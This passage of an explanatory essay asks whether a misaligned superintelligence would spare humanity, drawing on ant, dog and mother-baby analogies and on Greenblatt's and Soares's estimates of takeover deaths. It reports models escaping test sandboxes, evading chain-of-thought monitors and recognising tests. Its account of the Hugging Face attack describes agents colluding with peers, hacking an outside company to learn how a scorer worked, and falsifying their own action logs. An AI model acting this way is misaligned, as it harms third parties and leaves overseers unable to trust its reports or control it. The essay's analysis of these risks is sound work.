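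Suppose an AI could obtain a total of *W* and would lose a share *c* of it by sparing people. If the AI would give up any share smaller than *f* to keep them alive, it spares them when *f* > *c*, however large *W* is. But if it would give up only a fixed amount *K*, it spares them when *K* > *cW*. A larger *W* then makes people less safe, because the same share is a larger amount. So the claim that people are safe because the AI will be rich is wrong for an AI with a fixed amount of concern, at least if sparing them takes a share of everything it could obtain.

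Greenblatt replied that he meant the first kind of concern, where the AI will give up a small share of its resources however rich it becomes. He also thinks that few people, even among those who try hard to do the most good, would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He is probably right about people, because most of them think killing is worse than failing to create something good. Another reader objected that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share the human habit of ignoring how large the alternatives are. Neither has evidence about how such an AI would choose.

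Even an AI with the right kind of concern might not act on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at pursuing very small goals that have little to do with their main work, because someone has to notice the opportunity and make the arrangements. A builder who would pay £1 to save a nest may never look for one. German law partly solves this by making developers deal with the nests on their land. An AI might be much better than people at keeping track of small goals, and it would find people harder to overlook than builders find ants.

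### Concern for something that only resembles us

In the 2023 exchange, Soares agreed that an AI might well care a little about "something kinda like humans", but thought this wouldn't necessarily save the humans already alive. The AI might prefer to replace them with an improved copy of humanity, which he counts as killing them. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but, with enough power, might end the suffering of wild animals or redesign landscapes to suit their own taste. The result might be pleasant, but it would no longer be the nature they started with.

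People do a milder version of this to animals they like. Dog breeders love dogs, and some of them have produced dogs that can barely breathe. If the AI's concern is for happy human faces or friendly conversation, existing people may not be the best way to get more of either. A more capable AI could find better substitutes, so greater intelligence might make this problem worse.

Soares's objection is weaker if the AI respects what other beings want. Greenblatt thinks that if people came across aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet, people probably wouldn't do anything to them that the aliens considered as bad as death. He thinks an AI could plausibly have the same attitude, and such an AI wouldn't need to find humans ideal to spare them. Critics replied that very few of the values an AI could have would include this kind of respect, and that if we knew how to produce it, most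 of the alignment problem would be solved.

### When sparing people isn't cheap

The figures in billionths apply to an AI that is already secure and can wait. If leaving people alive early in a takeover raised its chance of losing by one in a thousand, sparing them would mean giving up, on average, a thousandth of everything it hoped to gain. That is a million times a billionth, so a very slight concern for people would no longer be enough.

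An impatient AI would also lose more from delay. If it valued everything 5% less for each year of waiting, a month's delay would reduce the total value by about 0.4%, nearly 300 million times the loss from galaxies that drift out of reach in that month. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also have less reason to attempt a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal from people.

Soares expects the fighting to be short because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the time when sparing people would be a major burden on the AI could be brief. But people would survive only if the AI didn't kill them during that time, and a disaster can kill everyone within a few weeks.

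### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized nearly all power, about half of the people then alive would die, on average, and humanity would have about a 25% chance of extinction. He also counts someone as dead if an AI changes them into a very different person without their informed consent.

He starts with industrial growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a small motive would be enough. That gives roughly a 70% chance that people survive the growth because of a small motive (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He adds some further chance that the AIs would care a lot, or wouldn't want to grow quickly. He estimates a 25% chance overall that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it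 kills everyone.

AIs might also want to kill people or remake them, which he thinks adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Killing people might help the AIs take over or stay in power, which adds roughly 5 more and brings the total to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. That adds 26 percentage points, so the expected death toll is about half of all people.

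The estimate depends heavily on the motive to keep people alive, much of which comes from trade with parties other than us. Greenblatt thinks an AI might meet aliens who would reward it for having spared humanity. He also includes acausal trade, in which two parties never communicate but each acts on its prediction of what the other will do. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he gave only about a 35% chance that the AIs themselves would care enough to use more than one part in ten billion of their resources to keep people alive. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, if the AIs cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

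If those two chances are independent, at least one motive is present about 84% of the time. Without trade, the figure falls to 35%. If the remaining motive, when present, still fails to save people 15% of the time, the chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of them rises to about 70%. So someone who doubts that aliens will pay for our survival should be much more pessimistic than Greenblatt, even if they accept all his other guesses. One reader pointed out that aliens might instead pay for frozen or digital copies of people, or for a pleasant zoo.

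Greenblatt has changed his estimates over time. In the 2023 discussion, he gave a 50% chance that AIs which took over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that they would then kill everyone. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%. After publishing his longer post, he became a little less optimistic and put the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity at about 35%. He calls the post "pretty low-effort notes". His estimates are most useful for seeing which assumptions he relies on.

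In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly all of them. He thinks people would fight back if machines were about to boil the oceans, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids can limit deaths for a time, but once they fail, deaths can rise very quickly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

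Levin puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in something like a zoo, at 29%. He puts the chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people at 8%, and the chance that it kills fewer at 63%. He says that if AI takes over, he expects about 89% of people to die. This seems much worse than Greenblatt's estimate, but it appears to count none of the 63% as takeovers. If half of all people die in the middle cases, the expected deaths are 29% + 4% = 33%, and dividing by the 37% chance of the first two outcomes gives 89%. If another 10 percentage points were takeovers with hardly any deaths, the figure would fall to about 70%.

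His point about extremes doesn't contradict Greenblatt's average either. An average of half could mean that everyone dies in half the cases and nobody dies in the rest.

### Which parts of the dispute evidence could settle

Simple geometry gives the Earth's share of sunlight, and measurements of how fast the universe is expanding give the number of galaxies lost to a delay of a given length. Neither is in serious dispute. The length of the delay is less certain because it depends on machines that don't exist yet, but better estimates of how fast factories could grow, and how much heat they would produce, would narrow the range.

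Whether an AI would care is also an empirical question, though a much harder one. Researchers can test whether today's systems will give up part of a goal to avoid harming someone, and whether they give up more when they have more to spare. They can also study how training produces such behaviour. But a system that is kind when people can switch it off might act differently when they can't, and nobody can safely run that experiment on a superintelligence. Nor can anyone yet test what distant aliens would trade for.

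The dispute is also partly about definitions and values. Suppose an AI scans people's brains without asking, destroys their bodies and runs the copies in a comfortable simulation. Greenblatt doesn't count this as death if the people would be fine with it after thinking it over. Another reader thought that many people, especially those who hope for an afterlife, would rather die. More facts about AI would change the number of deaths in each estimate, but they wouldn't settle this disagreement.

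### What a relocated colony gets

A wood ant colony that people move successfully keeps its queens and workers, and can go on hunting and breeding. But people decide whether it moves, when, and to which forest. The ants have no say, even when people act for the ants' own good, as the Berlin authority did when it refused the move. Brandenburg's leaflet warns that badly done relocations harm colonies, so even this limited kindness requires people who know what ants need.

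Ants probably lose little by having no say, because as far as anyone knows they have no plans beyond the life of the colony. People would lose much more. If an AI put everyone in well-run shelters, people could no longer choose where to live, whether to change their government or what to do with the rest of the Earth.

Christiano and Soares largely agree that more is at stake than survival. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and says he also cares a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation. Soares doesn't rule out that people might get a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer, but he thinks this matters little compared with losing the rest of the universe. A reader objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant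 galaxies, so anyone who warns of near-certain death should be sure it is near certain. The objection is fair, and a warning that people would lose control of their future is easier to defend than a warning that they would all die, because the first would still be true if the AI cared just enough to keep them alive.

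## Ants did not make us: design, training and oversight

Whether an AI would care enough about people to spare them depends partly on where its motives come from. Ants existed about 100 million years before humans, but they neither decided that humans should exist nor influenced what humans would want. People do decide whether to build an AI, and they train it. Critics of the ant comparison emphasize this difference most, and Carlsmith gives it more weight than any other objection to the second species argument.

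People can choose whether an AI exists, influence what it wants, examine it and switch it off. The ants in Hawking's valley could do none of this to the engineers. But once an AI was strong enough to resist, people could no longer undo the choice to build it, and they might be unable to examine it or stop it. They would then depend on whatever motives they had already given it.

The people who design the most capable AI systems are a small group working at a few companies. A farmer in Peru has hardly more say in those systems' goals than an ant has in the goals of engineers. Governments could give the farmer a say by regulating the companies, an option ants don't have.

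### Four ways to survive, and what ants had

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false, and the paper describes two ways each could fail. By "destroy" it means extinction, a population collapse lasting thousands of years, or people losing the ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity would still count as having survived if an AI only took over the government.

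| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty | Counterpart for ants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientists never work out how to build an extremely powerful AI | AI has improved quickly, and companies are spending heavily to improve it further | None in the event: human abilities might have stopped short, but didn't |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Companies and countries are in a race, and each gains by continuing | None |
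| Alignment | The AI's goals don't lead it to destroy humanity | The AI may compete with people for resources and resist their control | Partial: people don't want to destroy all ants, but ants did nothing to bring this about |
| Oversight | People detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy them | Safeguards sometimes fail, and small risks add up | None |

Ants as a whole have survived in roughly the third way. Cappelen and colleagues think "AI indifference" would be enough for humans to survive this way too, even if the AI didn't have saintly morals. They mean that the AI has no goal of destroying humanity, even as a means to something else. It might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave for space. This condition is stricter than indifference as defined earlier, which could still lead an AI to remove people who were in its way.

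They also explain why people couldn't rely on that kind of luck. If a company built an AI that flew off into space and harmed nobody, the company would then build one it could use. So being the makers exposes people to a danger ants never faced. Ants have had to live with one dominant species, but people might keep building more powerful AIs until one was dangerous.

The same problem affects oversight. Suppose people's safeguards have a 0.1% chance each year of failing so badly that an AI destroys humanity. Humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 years is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 3,000 years is about 5%. For a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years, the yearly risk must be about 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could keep the risk that low, because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. Experience,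 or using AI to make AI safer, might reduce the risk, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI's abilities would sometimes advance faster than the safeguards, and that a few such periods over thousands of years could be enough to destroy humanity.

To estimate the overall danger, they multiply the chances that each of the four ways of surviving fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that humanity is destroyed is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has only a 10% chance, it is about 66%. If we leave out a ban and oversight, the two ways with no counterpart for ants, the 6.25% rises to 25% and the 66% to 81%. Being able to forbid and supervise AI therefore helps a great deal only if people do it well.

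These figures are only illustrations, and the 50% for oversight may be too generous. It applies to cases where alignment has already failed, perhaps because the AI was good at hiding what it wanted. Such an AI would also be harder for supervisors to catch.

Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that Cappelen and colleagues show at most that AIs would come into conflict with people, not that AIs would destroy them. Nation states also make long-term plans, favour some people over others and fight, but this alone gives us little reason to expect them to destroy humanity. He adds that wanting some power doesn't mean wanting ever more of it. A father needs money to look after his children, but it isn't always in his interest to get more. And if companies would reject an AI that left for space, they have a much stronger reason to reject one that would kill them.

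Svarc is right that the argument needs a further step from conflict to destruction, and the earlier arguments about resources and threats are meant to supply it. His point about incentives is weaker, because it shows what companies will try to build, but they can reject only the dangerous motives they notice.

### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people make AI but deny that this lets people choose its goals. They argue that companies grow AIs instead of crafting them. In *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the website of their 2025 book, they say that AIs are code but differ from traditional software, in which a programmer wrote each instruction for a purpose.

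A language model starts as billions of random numbers. A training program shows the model a piece of text, has it predict the next word, and measures how far off the prediction was. The program then changes each number very slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a vast number of these changes, the model can write fluently. Developers then train it further by rewarding answers and actions that people, or other programs, rate highly. The developers choose the text and decide what to reward, but no one writes code that makes the model care about people.

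An AI system can learn the wrong habit even when its rewards are correct. Svarc describes an example from Shah and colleagues, who studied how AI systems pick up goals their makers didn't intend. The researchers wanted a language model to work out simple algebraic expressions, asking the user for any missing values. The model learned to ask at least one question every time, even when it had all the values. Svarc thinks this is much too trivial to support a fear of extinction, and he notes that Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to go wrong. The example therefore shows that this can happen, but not how often or how serious it would be.

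Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problem to get much worse in a superintelligence, as it did in human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sugar and sex instead of a desire to spread genes. Once people understood enough, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Soares tells a parable about an AI that kills everyone and then fills galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets look vaguely human, and their dances satisfy a strange drive the AI picked up in training, but nobody is watching and the AI itself feels nothing.

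Soares's parable shows that an AI could have learned its wants from human material and still have no use for humans. It illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it.

The contrast between growing and crafting also understates how much control the makers have. Breeders have changed animals' temperament without knowing anything about genes. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment with farmed foxes, letting only the tamest in each generation breed. By the tenth generation, about 18% of the cubs whimpered for people's attention and licked them, as dogs do. The experimenters had a head start, because fur farmers had already been breeding these foxes for decades. But they only had to be able to tell a tame fox from a fierce one, and didn't need to understand the foxes' brains.

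AI developers likewise don't need to read a model's goals from its numbers if they can judge them from its behaviour. But Belyaev had an advantage over them, because his foxes didn't know they were being tested and so couldn't act tame in order to be chosen.

### What tests of current systems show

A model trained on human writing learns from a great deal of affection, law and moral argument, along with plenty of cruelty. Companies then try to bring out the better part of what it learned. According to Anthropic's page *Alignment*, the company trains its Claude models to be "helpful, harmless, and honest" and tries to work out the ideal character for an AI assistant.

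Tests suggest that this kind of training can change behaviour a lot. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported results from more than 1,800 test scenarios. Each ran inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, which the testers had deliberately made easy to escape. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox:

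| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

In most of these scenarios, a model could not complete its task without leaving the sandbox. So Mythos 5.2 usually gave up its goal rather than cross a boundary, which an AI willing to do anything to reach its goal would not do. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that developers can't shape the AIs they train. It doesn't show that the model cares about people, because staying in the sandbox only requires obeying a rule, though a firm enough rule could protect people too.

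Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. The fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore mean that the model has become more restrained, better at recognising tests, or both.

Results from other tests are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests of the model as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer by itself. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds for customers, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. In long conversations, it got better at handling requests about biological weapons and worse at handling those about surveillance and influence operations. These tests mostly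 measure whether a model will help a person do harm, so an AI could do badly on them because it is too obedient rather than because it is indifferent.

Anthropic now considers the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", having called it "very low" until August 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation, the possibility that models' tendencies change suddenly as they get larger. If they do, good behaviour in today's systems would be weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

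The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises the AI companies, tentatively agrees with the "low" rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but he worries about how Anthropic argues for it. For each new model, the company explains how little has changed since the last one. He fears that it could keep defending an old conclusion this way after it has stopped being true.

People's ability to inspect AI may already be weakening. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies monitor that text for signs of trouble. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, another of Mowshowitz's commentaries, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. People can still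 read an AI's reasoning, which ants could never do with ours, but they can't assume the written reasoning is complete.

### How models weigh lives

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) also tested whose welfare language models value more in *Utility Engineering*. They gave the models many choices between two outcomes and worked out which values best explained the answers. Larger models chose more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in some countries many times more than lives in the United States, and valued its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American.

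If those answers reflect real values, they are worrying, but they don't show indifference, since GPT-4o gave every human life some weight. The method may also have produced part of the result, because Mazeika and colleagues made the models pick one of two outcomes. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that small changes in how a question is asked can shift models' apparent preferences, and that GPT-4o tended to treat lives in different countries as equal when it could give a neutral answer. A model's answer to an imaginary choice is also poor evidence of what it would do with real power.

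Studies of animals come closer to the ant comparison, because they test how a model treats beings less capable than humans. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė et al., 2025) found that language models were more likely than people to save one human over several animals. But when told that an animal was more capable than a particular human, the models tended to save the animal, so they may have been favouring mental ability rather than humans as such.

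The researchers offer that interpretation only tentatively. If it is right, and later systems keep the same values, it should worry people. Weighing lives by mental ability favours humans while they are the most capable beings being compared. A superintelligence that applied the same standard to itself and to us would put itself first. It might still give people considerable weight, as these models do with animals, but we would be relying on the kind of concern we show less intelligent creatures.

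### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could hack, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. OpenAI let a small team of outside researchers study what happened, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

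OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. By mistake, some of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat. They soon found one, but they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had got their answers and fail them. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up the check they were worried about.

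OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, The Decoder reported. METR found that stealing solutions was a less important motive than learning about the scorer, since many of the agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution.

The agents seem to have had nothing against Hugging Face. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because it would help the group and they were inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. At least one refused after reasoning that the activity was malicious.

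This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can harm outsiders without malice, as Hawking and Musk warned. The agents knew that what they were doing was wrong. But, as with Hawking's builders, we can't tell whether they cared about Hugging Face slightly or not at all. The agents also had a kind of loyalty to one another.

The attack is much weaker evidence about whether an AI would kill people. Breaking into a company's computers is a serious crime, but many people who would do it would never commit murder. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. Anyone using these agents to predict how a superintelligence would behave would need to know all three. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, and the researchers had so much material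 that they relied on AI systems to analyse most of it.

The main model in the attack was one that OpenAI used internally and described as highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly known model, accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the attack as typical of the AI systems most people use.

The attack is evidence both for and against the maker's advantage. Hugging Face stopped it by 13 July by cutting off the agents' access, and researchers then read more than a thousand records of what the agents had done and thought. No ant colony has ever stopped or inspected people in this way. But agents at OpenAI had been exchanging forbidden messages during training since May. In about 7% of the records that METR examined, the agent had falsified part of the log of its own actions. The cases METR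 found were small trials, aimed at fooling the scorer. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, but a falsified log also misleads any person who reads it.

Anthropic's models have also broken into outsiders' systems during tests. According to a list by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress in a letter that the test setup was to blame and that the incidents were not "evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from this position. The first explanation resembles a plea of ignorance. A better test environment would be enough if the models didn't understand what they were doing, but not if they understood and didn't mind.

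One of the METR investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents one of the likelier routes to a ban on dangerous research. They think a ban is most likely if the accident is large, an AI system clearly caused it, and nobody could easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. The second condition is the only one the Hugging Face attack clearly meets. Nobody died, and people can easily blame the attack on the impossible tasks and the weak barriers between agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released more capable models since.

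### A mother and her baby

Some people who worry about AI would rather compare humanity to a baby than to ants. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference in August 2025 that the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He proposed giving AI something like "maternal instincts", so that it would want to protect people even after it became far more capable than them. He admitted he didn't know how to do this.

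Mothers and newborns show that a huge gap in ability doesn't always lead to indifference. A newborn can't fight, bargain or understand what its mother is doing, but she gets up at three in the morning because it cries. A mother's care can be strong enough that she gives up sleep, money and sometimes her own life for the child.

The comparison with mothers and babies fails Bartha's test as evidence of what an AI is likely to do. Mothers care for babies because ancestors who ignored their young left fewer descendants, and evolution produced the hormones and feelings that make a baby's cry hard to bear. No such history connects an AI to people. Hinton doesn't claim that one does. He argues that engineers would have to do deliberately what evolution did for mothers. The comparison therefore gives engineers a goal but no reason to think they will reach it.

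Even the maternal instinct that evolution produced is imperfect. Many mammals abandon or eat some of their young when food is short. Parents can also care for the wrong young. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, partly because the chick's rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood. An AI with an imperfect copy of maternal instinct might likewise devote itself to some substitute for real people, as Soares fears.

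Babies also grow up, and good parents gradually stop making decisions for them. People would not catch up with a superintelligence in the same way, so a motherly AI might go on making their decisions forever.

Others hope that an intelligent enough AI will care about people without being designed to. In an opinion piece for Arab News, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh argues that people learned to seek power and status because they evolved amid scarcity and competition, and that an AI need not share those drives. This is a fair warning against treating AI as an ambitious human. But kindness also evolved, so by the same argument an AI need not share that either. Rafizadeh suggests that very high intelligence might itself favour kindness, and says that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest. Those people already had human feelings, however, and humanity's treatment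 of chickens suggests that being cleverer than another species doesn't make us kind to it. He concedes that nobody has observed intelligence at the level he is discussing.

### Wolves into dogs

People began turning wolves into dogs at least 14,000 years ago. In an analogy with AI, the dog can represent either the AI or people.

The comparison is encouraging if the AI is the dog. Dogs sleep in children's bedrooms, though they descend from wolves, which can kill an unarmed person. Over many generations, often without a plan, people made them tamer by keeping the friendlier animals and driving off or killing those that attacked, all without knowing how a dog's brain worked. Companies now develop AI in a similar way, training one version after another and keeping the ones that behave well.

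But dog breeders were always much cleverer than their dogs and could survive their mistakes. People might have neither advantage over a superintelligence. Dogs still kill thousands of people a year, mostly by giving them rabies, but a breeder whose dog bites someone can have it put down and choose a gentler one for the next litter. This kind of trial and error works for AI systems too weak to do irreparable harm. If an AI could destroy humanity the first time it failed, developers would have to learn how to get its motives right by practising on weaker ones.

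If people are the dogs, the weaker party does well by pleasing the stronger one. There are hundreds of millions of dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves. Dogs have even acquired features that seem to appeal to us. Kaminski and colleagues (2019) found that dogs have a well-developed muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, which wolves mostly lack. Raising the eyebrow makes a dog's eyes look larger and more like a baby's, and the researchers suggest that people favoured dogs that could do it.

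Dogs get some of their care by appealing to feelings that evolution gave people for looking after children. The examples of the dog and the baby both depend largely on human parental care, so they are not independent reasons for hope. People could appeal to similar feelings in an AI only if it had them.

The dog's position also has drawbacks. Owners decide whether their dogs may breed and when they should die, and most of the world's dogs have no owner to look after them. Under the definition of survival in *AI Survival Stories*, people who lived like well-kept pets would probably not count as having survived, because they could no longer make meaningful choices about their own lives.
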